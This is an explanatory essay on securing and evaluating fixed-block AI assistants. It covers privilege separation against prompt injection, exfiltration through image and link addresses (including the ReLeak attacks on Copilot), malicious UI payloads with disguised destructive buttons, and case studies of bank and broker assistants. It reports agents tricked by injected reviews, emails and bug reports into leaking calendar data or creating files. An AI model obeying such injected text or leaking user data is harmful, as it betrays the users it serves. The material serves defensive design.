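In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot take any action, and a privileged model takes the actions without seeing the text. The privileged model can pass along the quarantined model's answer as a variable whose contents it cannot read. This lets it show a user the summary of an email, but it cannot use reviews to choose between three funds because it cannot see what they say.

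Jacob and colleagues open a narrow channel between the two models, a technique they call type-directed privilege separation. The quarantined model may pass on only four types of data:

- integers, such as 7
- decimals, such as 4.5
- true or false
- a choice from a fixed list that the developers checked in advance

None of these values can contain an instruction, because an instruction needs free text. The quarantined model can return several values at once, and the model provider's structured-output feature enforces the schema. Jacob and colleagues keep the lists of values short, because a long list of integers could encode a sentence, with one number per letter. A single integer with hundreds of digits could do the same, so it is sensible to limit the range of each number too.

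The types of the fields matter more than the format. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a related design in which one agent turns each email into a validated JSON summary and another agent acts on it. A JSON summary can still contain whole sentences, which may carry part of an injection to the second agent.

### The shopping agent

Jacob and colleagues tested their method on an agent that buys products in WebShop, a simulated online shop with about 1.2 million products. The agent turns the user's request into a search, opens product pages and decides what to buy. An attacker can plant an injection in a product review.

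In the protected version, the quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10. `review_support` measures how strongly the review favours the product. `review_relevance` measures whether the review is coherent and about the right product. The privileged model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews, but not the reviews themselves.

Suppose a product has five reviews with support scores of 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. An attacker adds an injection to one of the reviews that scored 8, and the quarantined model gives that review a 0. The scores are now 0, 7, 8, 8 and 9, and the median is still 8. An average would have dropped from 8 to 6.4. If three of the five reviews were malicious, however, the attacker would control the median.

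Jacob and colleagues treat only the reviews as untrusted, so the privileged model still reads the rest of the product page, including the description. On a marketplace where anyone can sell, the system would need to treat descriptions as untrusted too.

### The results

The second test used a scheduling agent that negotiates meeting times by email. Its quarantined model reads the other person's emails, passes on a list of time slots, each chosen from a fixed set, and puts the meeting description in a sealed variable. The attacker's emails asked for the user's private calendar entries.

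The third test used an agent that fixes software bugs. The attacker added a line to the bug report asking the agent to create an unrelated file. The shopping and scheduling agents ran on GPT-4o, and the bug-fixing agent ran on GPT-5.2.

| Task | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected | Task success, unprotected | Task success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
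| Scheduling | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The zeros follow from the design, and Jacob and colleagues measured them mainly as a check. The figures for the unprotected agents are less general because they come from one prepared attack per task on models that are now old. A newer model might resist these attacks, and a persistent attacker might find better ones.

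The protection did not measurably reduce task success in shopping or scheduling. Results differed by three of 500 shopping requests and one of 100 email threads, which could easily be chance. Both tasks need only a little information from the untrusted text. An agent can judge a product by its scores and arrange a meeting from a list of free slots.

### Why bug fixing suffered

The protected agent fixed 81 of 180 bugs, compared with 123 for the unprotected one. The protected agent's quarantined model reads the bug report, explores the code and passes on a category such as "off-by-one bug", an estimate of the fix's size, and a list of suspicious places. Each place is described by a file number, a first and last line, and a role, such as "region suspected to contain the bug".

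This shows the privileged model where to look but not what the program should do instead. Suppose a user reports that a calendar puts undated events at the top and asks for them at the bottom. The quarantined model can pass on "logic flaw" and lines 40 to 55 of a file, but it has no field for "undated events belong at the bottom", so the privileged model has to guess the intended order from the code. Jacob and colleagues likewise attribute the loss to how much real bug reports depend on explanations in ordinary language.

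In an earlier attempt to make up for the missing text, a planning model that sees only the safe values writes three possible repair plans. A quarantined judge compares them with the original report and returns the number of the best one. An injection in the report can therefore make the judge pick a worse plan, but it cannot add a fourth plan.

Jacob and colleagues argue that 45.0 per cent is still useful, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 without protection scored 48.0 per cent on the benchmark their bugs came from. The comparison is loose because they removed requests for new features from their version. Losing 42 of 123 fixes is a large loss for a software company, though it may be acceptable when anyone on the internet can file a bug report.

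The first two tasks are the better guide to a fixed-block assistant, because most blocks show a score, a category, a date or a list of items, which fit the four types. If the brokerage built a block for fund reviews, the quarantined model would score each review, ordinary software would compute the median, and the block would show "Median rating 8 out of 10, from 212 reviews". No privileged model would have to read the scores, so an injection in a review could change only that review's scores. But a block that explained why reviewers disliked a fund would have the same problem as the bug-fixing agent.

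### False data in a valid form

Jacob and colleagues name three limits of their method. The agent needs at least two models, which adds cost and delay. A good schema can be hard to find, and the one for bug fixing took considerable testing. Developers also have to predict which facts will matter before seeing the texts, and any fact without a field is lost.

The third limit is that false information can still get through. An attacker who writes a convincing fake review does not need an injection, because the quarantined model reads the review correctly and gives it a 9. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation. The model has to read the data to make a decision, so false data lead to a bad decision even though the model does not mistake them for a command.

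Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this risk in their design for a product recommender. A model processes each review separately and sorts its content into fixed categories such as "good price". A malicious review can claim every advantage on the list, but so can an ordinary dishonest one. However, the design stops a review of one toaster from discrediting another toaster. The brokerage could reduce the remaining risk with methods that predate language models, such as accepting reviews only from customers who own the fund.

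### Leaks through images and links

A block can leak private data even if everything it shows is correct. When an app loads an image from the internet, it sends the image's full address to the server that stores the image, and servers commonly log these addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how attackers use this. An injection makes the model add private text, such as the user's email address, to the address of an image on the attacker's server. The app requests the image, and the attacker reads the private text in the log.

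The user may see only a harmless picture, or nothing at all. A link can leak data the same way when the user clicks it, or before that if the app loads a preview in the background.

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 3 December 2026) described three flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails, chats and files. The flaws allowed an attacker to steal such data by sending an email. The email took effect when Copilot retrieved it for an ordinary request, even if the recipient had not opened it. One of the three routes used an image address, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). A safe image block would have closed only that route. Microsoft had fixed all three flaws by 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

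Predefined blocks are not automatically safe from this. In version 0.10 of A2UI's Basic Catalog, the Image component takes an address in a field called `url`. An A2UI catalog can also include functions that run on the user's device, and one possible use is opening a web address. An image block from an approved catalog can therefore leak data if the model supplies the address. The brokerage can avoid this by asking the model for a company instead:

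```json
{"id": "logo", "component": "Image",
 "url": "any address the model writes"}

{"id": "logo", "component": "CompanyLogo",
 "company": "one of the firm's listed companies"}
```

With the second component, the software looks up the company in the firm's own records and takes the logo's address from there, so the model can't put an account balance in it.

An assistant that has to open pages across the web cannot work from such a short list. OpenAI points out that even a list limited to well-known sites can be bypassed, because many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at the attacker's. Strict lists also cause frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

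OpenAI lets ChatGPT load a web address automatically only if a separate program has already recorded that exact address. The program collects addresses from the public web without access to any user's conversations, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain the user's private data. Otherwise, ChatGPT has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to proceed. The check doesn't establish that the page is trustworthy or free of prompt injections.

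Even a choice among public addresses can leak information, because the server's owner learns which one the assistant requested. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Embrace The Red, a security researcher's blog, notes that repeated requests could add up to a larger leak. It suggests storing each response for a few minutes or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session.

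The same applies to the brokerage's logos. If 64 logos sit on an outside server, that server's owner can learn up to log₂ 64 = 6 bits from each request. That could be enough to reveal which company a customer has just asked about, even without an attack. If the brokerage keeps the logos on its own server, no outsider receives the requests.

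## Errors that still appear in approved blocks

Validation checks a record's form, not whether the result suits the question. A chart can therefore pass every check and still mislead the customer.

### Four errors that pass validation

Suppose the customer asks on 20 June how the technology shares have done "this year", and the model picks the past twelve months instead of the period since 1 January. The chart then shows a 24 per cent rise, although the shares have risen only 9 per cent since 1 January. The schema accepts the chart because it allows both periods. *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from a travel database, where the system reads "the first quarter" as January and ignores the year.

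Now suppose the period is right, and the chart shows the technology shares up 9 per cent and the index up 8 per cent. These are returns before fees. If the customer pays a fee of 1.5 per cent of the account's value at the end of the period, the return after fees is

1.09 × 0.985 − 1 ≈ 7.4 per cent,

which is less than the index. The model made no mistake here. The developers left out the fees, and every customer gets the same misleading comparison until they change the block.

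The scale of a chart can mislead too. If the brokerage draws the 9 and 8 per cent as bars on an axis that starts at zero, the taller bar is 1.125 times the height of the other. If the charting software starts the axis at 7.5 per cent to save space, the taller bar is three times the height of the other. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (2019) found that cutting off the axis made differences seem more important in both bar and line charts. Clearly marking the break did not reliably correct this, and people could read the values accurately and still get an exaggerated impression of the difference. A line chart has no single correct scale, so the brokerage has to choose a rule and test it on many accounts.

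The fourth error is a button whose action doesn't match its label, such as a "View order" button that sells the shares. This can happen if the catalog has a general button whose label and action the model fills in separately. Each value is valid on its own, and an ordinary schema does not check that they match.

### Whether users notice

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, compared a commercial tool that turns questions into SQL with writing SQL by hand. Twenty analysts and graduate students who knew SQL did the same 12 tasks, ten people using each method. The tool's users took 31 per cent less time per query, but they answered 46 per cent of the tasks correctly, compared with 64 per cent for those who wrote the SQL themselves. With so few people, the gap in accuracy could be due to chance.

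More than half of the wrong answers came from queries that ran without error and returned a plausible result (34 of 65 with the tool and 26 of 43 by hand). In one task, users had to count the authors named Adam. Four of the tool's ten users submitted a query that also counted people with the surname Adams, and got 39 instead of 21. These users could read and edit the SQL before running it, whereas a brokerage customer sees only the chart.

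People without training check even less. For *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 20 novices to complete three tasks each with ChatGPT, which drew 178 charts. Of these, 42 were unusable or hard to use, and 50 had truncated axes. Across the 60 sessions, participants tried to verify the data only three times and mostly reacted when something looked broken. Two participants received nearly identical charts of film budgets and revenues that showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged each year's films in one and added them up in the other. A fixed-block assistant would avoid many of the design flaws, such as missing units, because developers can correct them once in the block. But a schema that permits both averages and totals would accept either film chart.

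Among the 18 visualisation practitioners in *Vibe Analysis* (2026), eight looked for visible errors in AI output, five checked a few data points, and three compared the output with the raw data. Looking for visible errors would miss a chart that covers the wrong period, because nothing in it looks wrong.

Few studies measure how often people catch errors that researchers have planted. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44 per cent of the planted errors, while objecting to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 per cent of two-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors. These rates don't apply to charts, but customers too would probably question a return of 240 per cent more often than one of 24 per cent.

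The brokerage could measure its own rate with a design like that of *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026). In that experiment, the researchers planted errors in four of ten statements drawn from data, changing the statement in two and removing a filter from the calculation in the other two. The brokerage could show testers ten questions, each with its chart, make four of the charts show the wrong period or account, and count how many of those four the testers report.

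### Whether a polished display earns more trust

In the ChatGPT study, participants rated their confidence in the results at 3.7 out of 5 on average. Eight of the 20 seemed to base their trust on how clear the charts looked. One called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although that person's charts averaged 2.4 design flaws.

*The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025) tested LinkQ, a system that writes queries for a database of linked facts and displays the results. The 14 participants all worked in AI and data science. The researchers told them that LinkQ would make mistakes, demonstrated one, and put warning icons beside text the model had written. Participants still often believed wrong answers, citing the visual displays and the model's explanations as reasons. When LinkQ returned *Gladiator* as the best-picture winner of 2023,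 one participant remembered that the film was old but thought its sequel might have won.

The researchers suspect that the participants' favourite display, a diagram of LinkQ's steps, did the most harm. It seemed to make people think LinkQ was carrying out each step correctly.

These results suggest that a clear display can make people less careful. However, neither study tested the same wrong answer as both a chart and a paragraph, so there is little direct evidence that people trust blocks more than text.

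### Restating the request

The brokerage can print its interpretation above the chart:

> Technology shares in all accounts, 1 January to 20 June 2026, before fees, compared with the S&P 500

The line should give exact dates rather than repeat the customer's ambiguous "this year." Ordinary software should generate it, like the chart's title, because a line written by the model might not match the chart. Each setting in the line can also open a menu, so the customer can correct it with a tap.

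SQLucid, a more elaborate version of this idea, explains each database query in numbered, plain-English steps that users can edit or add to. Tian and colleagues compared it with two older designs, one with drop-down menus for correcting terms and one with multiple-choice questions. All three used the same underlying model, which got about half the queries right on the first attempt. The 30 participants tried every design and could skip tasks.

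| Design | Completed tasks that were correct | Average confidence (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Editable explanation (SQLucid) | 85% | 6.4 |
| Drop-down menus | 67% | 5.3 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 56% | 3.8 |

With SQLucid, people who had never used SQL solved 5.4 of eight tasks on average, nearly as many as the experts' 5.9. In a second test, eight people reached 81.6 per cent accuracy with the written steps alone. Highlighting the relevant data and showing intermediate results raised this to 84.3 per cent. Most of the benefit may come from the written steps, though eight people are too few to be sure.

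An earlier study by some of the same researchers found no such benefit. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024) gave 26 people queries that models had got wrong. Participants repaired 55 per cent of them by editing the SQL directly, 56 per cent with a step-by-step explanation, 60 per cent with a diagram and 53 per cent with a chatbot. These differences could easily be due to chance. Most participants found the step-by-step explanation useful for spotting errors, but half did not find it useful for repairing them. The explanation's menus let participants replace one term with another but not add a missing condition.

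Errors should be easier to repair in the brokerage's chart, because every setting has a menu. Noticing an error is harder than repairing it. Participants in both studies had to produce a correct query, whereas a customer glancing at a phone may never read the line above the chart. Customers would therefore probably catch fewer errors than SQLucid's users did.

People who can edit the interpretation may also feel safer than they are. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) found that people felt more in control when they could edit the AI's assumptions and planned steps. SQLucid's users were very confident, yet 15 per cent of the tasks they completed were wrong.

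### Showing the source and date

A note such as "Prices from the market feed, 19 June, 4 p.m." lets a customer spot outdated data. In the LinkQ study, seven of the 14 participants followed links to the source to confirm an answer, and they trusted answers less when they could not. Four accepted answers without checking them.

A source note would not reveal that the chart covers the wrong period or leaves out fees. *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026) argues that users need to know more than where the data came from. It also warns that people may miss serious errors even when they are given explanations and signs of uncertainty. For fees, showing returns after fees by default would be more dependable than adding a note.

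### Whether prose would expose the error

One objection to fixed blocks is that they hide errors a written answer would reveal. If a chatbot wrote, "Over the past twelve months, your technology shares rose 24 per cent," the customer would see at once that it had used the wrong period. The chatbot might also mention that the figure excludes fees. A chart with a vague title would not show the period or say that fees were excluded.

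The restated request answers much of this objection because it gives the same information in the same place every time, and the customer can change it directly. A paragraph reveals an interpretation only if the model happens to include it. In the study by Lee, Ward and colleagues, ChatGPT was free to explain its charts but did not describe what about a third of them plotted. It also combined data in ways it did not disclose, as with the film budgets.

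However, the restated request can include only settings that the block has. Suppose the customer adds "not counting the shares I bought in March", and the chart has no setting for this. The line above the chart still looks complete, so the customer has to notice that the condition is missing. A chatbot could explain that it couldn't exclude those shares, but it might also ignore the condition. ChatGPT failed to follow instructions in 12 of the 60 sessions, mostly by carrying out only part of a request.

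The brokerage could add a true-or-false field to the record to mark whether a request includes a condition that the chart cannot apply. If the model sets the field to true, the software shows a prewritten notice that the chart leaves out part of the request. Like a chatbot's explanation, this works only if the model recognises the problem. A visible, editable interpretation is easier to check than a paragraph for anything the block has a setting for, but prose is better for the rest of the request unless developers add such a notice.

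### Confirmation before an action

Approved blocks can still contain misleading charts, which can lead customers to bad decisions, and mislabelled buttons, which can trigger actions customers haven't decided to take. Microsoft's security guidance for AG-UI, a protocol that connects apps with AI agents, recommends that developers add approval steps for high-risk operations and filter sensitive data out of results before sending them to the user's device.

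A confirmation helps only if it describes the action the software is about to take. If a "View order" button leads to a sale, the software should ask, "Sell 40 shares for about $6,200?" It should generate this question from the pending order, not from the button's label. Microsoft's guidance gives no figures on how many mistakes confirmations prevent. Since people learn to click through frequent warnings, the brokerage should save confirmations for actions such as trades and withdrawals.

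### Detecting malicious payloads

A payload is the structured message that tells a renderer what to draw. An attacker could alter one through an injected instruction or a compromised plug-in without violating the schema. *AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026) describes a "View invoice" button whose hidden action wipes an account, and a dashboard that shows an internal salary field in place of the intended figure. The schema checks that the label is text and that the data path has the right form, but not whether the label matches the action or whether the user should see the data.

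Uddin and Hajira found no public collection of such payloads, so they generated one. A program built 3,000 harmless payloads for five kinds of application, including booking, online shopping and dashboards. It then made 1,000 malicious ones by altering harmless ones in five ways:

- adding fields that ask for passwords or payment details
- connecting displays to private data
- giving destructive buttons harmless labels
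- changing the order of steps so that approval comes too early
- burying the content in many extra layers and components

The malicious payloads therefore resembled the harmless ones, which made the test more realistic. For each payload, the software calculated 18 numbers, including counts of components and sensitive words, the depth of nesting, and how often a harmless label accompanied a risky action.

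Uddin and Hajira trained three detectors on 3,200 of the payloads and tested them on the other 800, of which 200 were malicious. The first, a random forest, combines the votes of many decision trees trained on payloads labelled as harmless or malicious. The second, an autoencoder, is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild harmless payloads and flags any payload it rebuilds badly. The third, an isolation forest, needs no labels and flags payloads that are easy to separate from the rest.

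| Detector | Attacks caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 148 | 3 |
| Autoencoder | 147 | 39 |
| Isolation forest | 87 | 28 |

The random forest did best, but it needs examples of past attacks. The autoencoder caught almost as many attacks without such examples, so a firm with no history of attacks could start with it, but it raised 13 times as many false alarms.

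The random forest caught every payload with excessive layers. The 52 attacks it missed were mostly disguised buttons, along with some leaks of private data. It classifies each payload as a whole, so a small change has little effect. If one button out of 20 components has a misleading label, the mismatch score is only 1/20 = 0.05. Uddin and Hajira suggest examining each component separately.

In real use, false alarms would matter more than the table suggests, because a quarter of the test payloads were malicious. Suppose one payload in 10,000 is malicious and the random forest keeps the same error rates. Out of a million payloads, it would catch 74 of the 100 attacks and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 70 would be real. Uddin and Hajira acknowledge that the study used no real traffic and no attackers who adapted to the detector.

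A fixed-block assistant can prevent many of these errors without a detector. Developers can build a "View order" button as its own block, with the label and action fixed together, so that the model supplies only the order. They can also list the data each block may display and leave out the salary field. A detector is more useful for applications with general components, where developers cannot list every valid combination in advance.

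### Imitation of trusted interfaces

Approved blocks can also make someone else's message look like it came from the firm. Suppose the brokerage lets an outside tax adviser's agent send A2UI messages to its app. The agent could combine an approved card, a text field and a button into a form that asks for the customer's password. Because the app draws the form with its own components, the form would look just like the brokerage's real login form.

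The notes to A2UI's Python software kit warn that malicious agents could imitate legitimate interfaces to deceive users, hide scripts in a component's properties, or slow the app down with overly complex layouts. The project tells developers to treat every agent outside their control, and any interface description it sends, as potentially untrusted. It makes them responsible for checking the data, isolating embedded content and protecting passwords.

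A2UI's description of its design likewise puts security "firmly in the developer's hands", since developers can build their own restrictions into components. An approved catalog is therefore only as safe as its components and the rules for who may use them. The brokerage could give outside agents a smaller catalog without text fields and have its own software label their blocks with the sender's name. It could also keep its login form out of every catalog and tell customers that the assistant never asks for a password.

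## Coverage and upkeep in working systems

A customer whose question fits no block gets no answer, so companies that run fixed-block assistants keep adding question types and correcting old ones. Bank of America's Erica has the longest record, and Interactive Brokers' Ask IBKR is closer to the brokerage example.

### Erica

Bank of America launched its assistant Erica in 2018 because people who had its app still phoned to order a chequebook or ask about a transaction. Its technology chief, Hari Gopalkrishnan, told American Banker that customers could not find these features under three levels of menus on a small screen. Erica let them ask in plain English. It recognises more than 700 intents, each of which leads to a curated answer or a workflow.

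The $20 payment to Jorge is a workflow. The software matches the request to a payment through Zelle, a US transfer service, finds Jorge in the customer's contacts and writes "Lunch last week" in the memo field before it asks for confirmation. The account and the contact come from existing records. The memo can hold almost any words, but they come from the customer, who sees them before the payment is sent.

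For other intents, Erica returns prewritten text, including a joke about a student who ate his homework because the teacher had called it a piece of cake. Erica therefore uses both stored answers and blocks, the two most restricted degrees of output freedom.

Customers start by typing to Erica about 40 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, they open a home page with notices, such as one about an upcoming subscription price increase. If the same split holds for Erica's two million daily interactions, about 800,000 a day start with a typed question. Customers who type a question usually see a list of common questions and pick the closest one. This takes an extra tap, but it lets them correct a misreading before any answer appears. If nothing on the list fits, Erica suggests related topics or offers a conversation with an employee.

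Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025) reports more than 75,000 updates to Erica since launch. That is about 29 a day over seven years, or more than 100 for each stored response. The bank does not define an update, so it might be anything from a single added phrase to a whole workflow. Nikki Katz, the bank's head of digital, told American Banker that the work is a constant search for new ways people might ask the same question, and for what Erica should be allowed to do next. The original team included linguists with doctorates, as well as legal, risk and compliance staff. *'The data has to be perfect'* (Crosman, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the chief executive, Brian Moynihan, was still talking about how hard it is to develop and maintain Erica with precision.

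The bank does not disclose what Erica costs. Emmett Higdon, an analyst at Javelin Strategy and Research, guessed that the bank had spent hundreds of millions of dollars connecting the data behind Erica.

### The bank's case against a large language model

Gopalkrishnan gave two reasons for keeping large language models out of Erica. One was cost, because customers type short messages and the bank would have paid a great deal to train and run a large model just to match them to intents. The other was accuracy, because even a 2 per cent hallucination rate is too high for a bank. Steven Ramirez, a consultant outside the bank, added that a firm can validate an older model, track changes in its behaviour and expect the same answer to the same question.

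The accuracy argument is much weaker against a model that only chooses the intent than against one that writes the answers, because customers would never read the intent model's sentences. Erica can also choose the wrong intent, and the bank has published no error rate for that. In the test by Rodrigues and Vas, a classifier from the same family as one of Erica's original models missed far more out-of-scope requests than the large language model did. Higdon thought the bank could eventually put a more modern model on top of the same data. Cost and repeatability are better reasons than accuracy for leaving the interpreter alone.

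The bank also reports that more than 98 per cent of users find the information they need. Among 20 million regular users, that could leave as many as 400,000 who do not. The 98 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the bank does not explain how it measures success. The figure counts users rather than requests, so someone who fails once in ten attempts may still count as having found what they need. It may also include people who only read a notice or whom Erica passed to an employee.

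Even if Erica failed to answer 2 per cent of requests, it would be more reliable than a chatbot that answered 2 per cent falsely. Suppose two customers ask about the fee for sending money abroad. One uses Erica, finds no matching question and spends ten minutes in a chat with an employee. The other uses the chatbot, reads that the transfer is free, sends the money and finds a $45 charge on the next statement. The first customer knew to look elsewhere, but the second had no reason to. The bank can also find unanswered requests in its logs, whereas a false answer looks like a success until somebody complains.

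The two failures can still be weighed against each other. Let *U* be the average cost of an unanswered request and *E* the average cost of a false answer. Suppose a chatbot answers all of 100 requests and gets 2 wrong, while a fixed-block assistant leaves 10 unanswered and shows a wrong answer in 0.5. The fixed-block assistant is cheaper if

10*U* + 0.5*E* < 2*E*,  which is the same as  *E* > 6.7*U*.

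If an unanswered request takes $8 of staff time, the fixed-block assistant is cheaper when the average false answer costs more than about $53. A wrong statement about a payment could easily cost that much, but a wrong opening time usually would not. The bank's refusal to accept a 2 per cent error rate is therefore reasonable for many of its questions, but not as a general rule. Whether it is reasonable also depends on how often Erica itself shows a wrong answer, which the bank has not published.

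### CashPro Chat and Ask Merrill

Coverage looks much lower in CashPro Chat, the version of Erica that Bank of America added to its platform for corporate clients in 2023. Its containment rate, the share of inquiries it handles without a human, is about 43 per cent.

This is consistent with the 98 per cent for consumers, because a client who reaches an employee may well find the information. Corporate treasurers' questions are also probably more varied than consumers', since they approve payments, send wires and retrieve documents on a platform with many features. Containment alone is a poor measure of quality, because a client who accepts a wrong answer never asks for an employee. Abbey Novack, who manages the service, told American Banker that the bank wants to raise the containment rate by expanding the topics CashPro Chat covers, which means more content to write and check.

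A good handover makes gaps in coverage less disruptive. When Erica transfers a customer to an employee, it forwards the transcript, and the customer does not have to log in again. This lowers *U* in the calculation above.

Ask Merrill, a version for the bank's wealth management staff, has about 10,000 stored answers and about 23,000 users a month. Staff review the answers once a year and update some of them more often. The annual review alone means checking about 40 answers every working day. At 15 minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours a year, which is more than one full-time job, not counting the time to write new answers.

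Approved text can also become false between reviews. If a fee changes at a random time of year and nobody notices until the annual review, the old figure stays on the screen for six months on average. Data binding avoids this where a system already holds the fact. For example, Ask Merrill fetches the current status of a wire transfer from another system, so nobody has to update that part of the answer.

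The work seems to reduce calls for support. Calls to the centre that supports Ask Merrill's users fell by about 38 per cent over six years, while use of the tool rose by 39 per cent. The use of Erica for Employees, which has about 614 workflows for technical and personnel questions, coincided with a 55 per cent fall in calls to the help desk. The bank credits the assistant for all these results, although other changes to its systems over the six years may have contributed to the 38 per cent fall.

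### Generative AI for the bank's staff

Bank of America has since moved closer to large language models, mainly for its own employees. *Inside Bank of America's 'build once' AI strategy* (Lazzaro, 2026) describes how the bank let its divisions try about 15 projects outside the Erica platform. Gopalkrishnan concluded that they were "reinventing the wheel a lot", and in 2025 the bank built a second generation of the platform for newer models. The platform can work with several models and replace them over time, so in principle the bank could change the interpreter without rebuilding every workflow.

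In July 2026 Bank of America added generative AI to EricaAssist, which more than 18,000 customer service employees use during calls. The model summarises why a client is calling, gathers relevant information and recommends next steps in under three seconds, and calls with EricaAssist are nearly a minute shorter on average (Bank of America, 2026). The employee can stop a false statement before the client hears it, but must notice it during the call. The bank gives no figures on how often employees catch such statements.

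The Ask Merrill team is testing a more cautious use. Its guidance on a deceased client's account is a six-page presentation, which a model turns into short answers that an employee reviews and approves. If the employee approves the answers before anyone uses them, they are ordinary prewritten text. The model then reduces the work of writing, though someone still has to check every draft.

### Ask IBKR

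Interactive Brokers' tool answers questions about a client's investments, such as "What sector am I underweight compared to the S&P 500?" Its launch announcement listed four groups of questions: portfolio metrics, allocation, holdings and activity. The product page, *Ask IBKR*, lists a fifth, performance attribution, which breaks down returns by sector and compares them with an index.

The interface shows people what it covers before they ask. Praissman describes a window with categories on the left and ready-made questions in the centre. As the client types, the tool suggests complete questions and fills in settings such as the benchmark, the period and the account. The client can change these from drop-down menus, so if the tool misreads "this year", the client can easily correct it. Suggestions also steer people away from questions that have no block, which is easier than refusing them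 afterwards.

It is less clear whether Ask IBKR writes any free text. The graph and tables in Praissman's desktop example have no written commentary. A question about interest returns only a calculated amount and some recommended follow-up questions. In its launch announcement, the company promises a "visualized answer" and techniques that avoid the uncertainty of generative AI, but it does not explain those techniques or rule out generated sentences. On this evidence, Ask IBKR is probably a fixed-block assistant. It could still be one if it displayed a line such as "Your portfolio earned $412 in interest", as long as developers wrote the sentence and software inserted the amount.

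At launch, the company planned to extend the tool's coverage to company fundamentals, tax lots (the separate purchases that make up a holding) and corporate actions such as share splits. It listed all three among the tool's subjects on its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, according to JBizNews' *Transcript* (2026). It also said that responses had become "more direct and relevant", but did not say whether their form had changed.

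The company uses user feedback to help decide which questions to support next. This is sensible, but feedback and logs will tend to undercount demand for questions the tool has never supported. People who see a list of suggestions may ask only those questions, and people who have been refused a few times may stop trying.

### A chatbot for the same accounts

In June 2026 Interactive Brokers let clients connect their accounts to Claude. Interactive Brokers (2026) gives example questions that require more than looking up a figure, such as what it would take to reduce technology shares from 18 to 10 per cent of a portfolio. It presents the connection as an addition to Ask IBKR, which remains available. The company has since extended the connection to ChatGPT, Grok, Perplexity and other AI applications.

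Interactive Brokers' *Talk to Your Portfolio* (2026), written by an employee, shows a much wider range of requests. The writer owned a fractional number of Meta shares and asked Claude what it would take to reach 100, the number needed to sell a standard call option against them. Claude calculated the extra investment and the added interest, since the account used borrowed money. When asked for a hedge, Claude found that the largest holding, a financial technology company, moved more closely with the S&P 500 than with the Nasdaq, and calculated how many shares of a fund to sell. A catalog would need several new blocks for this conversation, and few developers would have anticipated that combination. The writer was very impressed, but the article promotes the company's own product and doesn't describe any check of the calculations.

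The broker takes much less responsibility for these answers. According to Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, the company does not review what the connected AI writes or guarantee the data that clients receive through it. Clients must verify the information themselves and are responsible for every order from their account.

The broker restricts the AI's actions rather than what it can display. In the standard arrangement, the AI can only draft a trade instruction, which appears in a separate tab for the client to edit and submit. This prevents a model's mistake from automatically becoming an order, but the client could still be persuaded by the mistake and place one.

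The broker has already loosened this restriction for some clients. Bulusu (2026), in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*, reported in October that connected AI platforms can submit orders without approval of each trade. These orders come from a separate part of the account that the client funds with cash. The AI cannot borrow money or sell short there, which limits the possible loss even when nobody checks each trade.

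### Tableau Ask Data and Power BI Q&A

Before chatbots became common, the business tools Tableau Ask Data, released in 2019, and Microsoft's Power BI Q&A turned typed questions into standard charts. An employee could type "sales by region last year" and get a bar chart. For both tools, someone who knew the data first had to choose which fields people could ask about and add synonyms, so that "revenue" would lead to a column called "sales".

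Tableau retired Ask Data from its cloud service in February 2024. It said advances in language technology had allowed it to develop a better way to ask questions, and pointed customers to Tableau Pulse, which tracks selected figures and uses generative AI to summarise changes in them. Microsoft scheduled Power BI Q&A for retirement in December 2026 and recommends switching to its Copilot assistant, which can create charts and write about them.

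These decisions are stronger evidence against the old interpreters than against fixed charts. Either company could have kept its display and used a large language model only to read the question. Both chose products that also write text, which suggests they saw demand for explanations as well as figures. But both had a new AI product to sell, so the retirements are weak evidence of what customers wanted.

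### What another question type costs

Suppose the fictional brokerage wants to support the question about reducing technology shares from 18 to 10 per cent of a portfolio. If the portfolio is worth $100,000, a customer who keeps the proceeds in the account has to sell $8,000 of technology shares. A customer who withdraws the proceeds has to sell $8,889, because the withdrawal shrinks the whole portfolio. The developers have to pick one meaning or add a setting to choose between them. They also need a query that finds the current holdings, test accounts with known answers, and a rule for shares that are hard to sell. The firm's lawyers have to decide whether a specific amount to sell counts as advice.

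Whether this is worth the effort depends on how many people ask. Suppose the block costs $30,000 to build, lasts five years and needs $4,000 of upkeep a year, and each request it handles saves $8 of staff time. It pays for itself if customers use it at least

(30,000 / 5 + 4,000) / 8 = 1,250

times a year. Erica's 800,000 typed questions a day come to about 290 million a year, so a question that makes up only one in 200,000 of them would pass the test. A brokerage with a million questions a year would need one in 800. A small firm will therefore leave far more questions unanswered than a large bank, even if its developers are just as good.

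Each addition also covers less than the one before. Suppose customers ask 10,000 kinds of question, the second most common half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If the firm always builds the most common ones first, it gets this coverage:

| Question types built | Share of requests covered |
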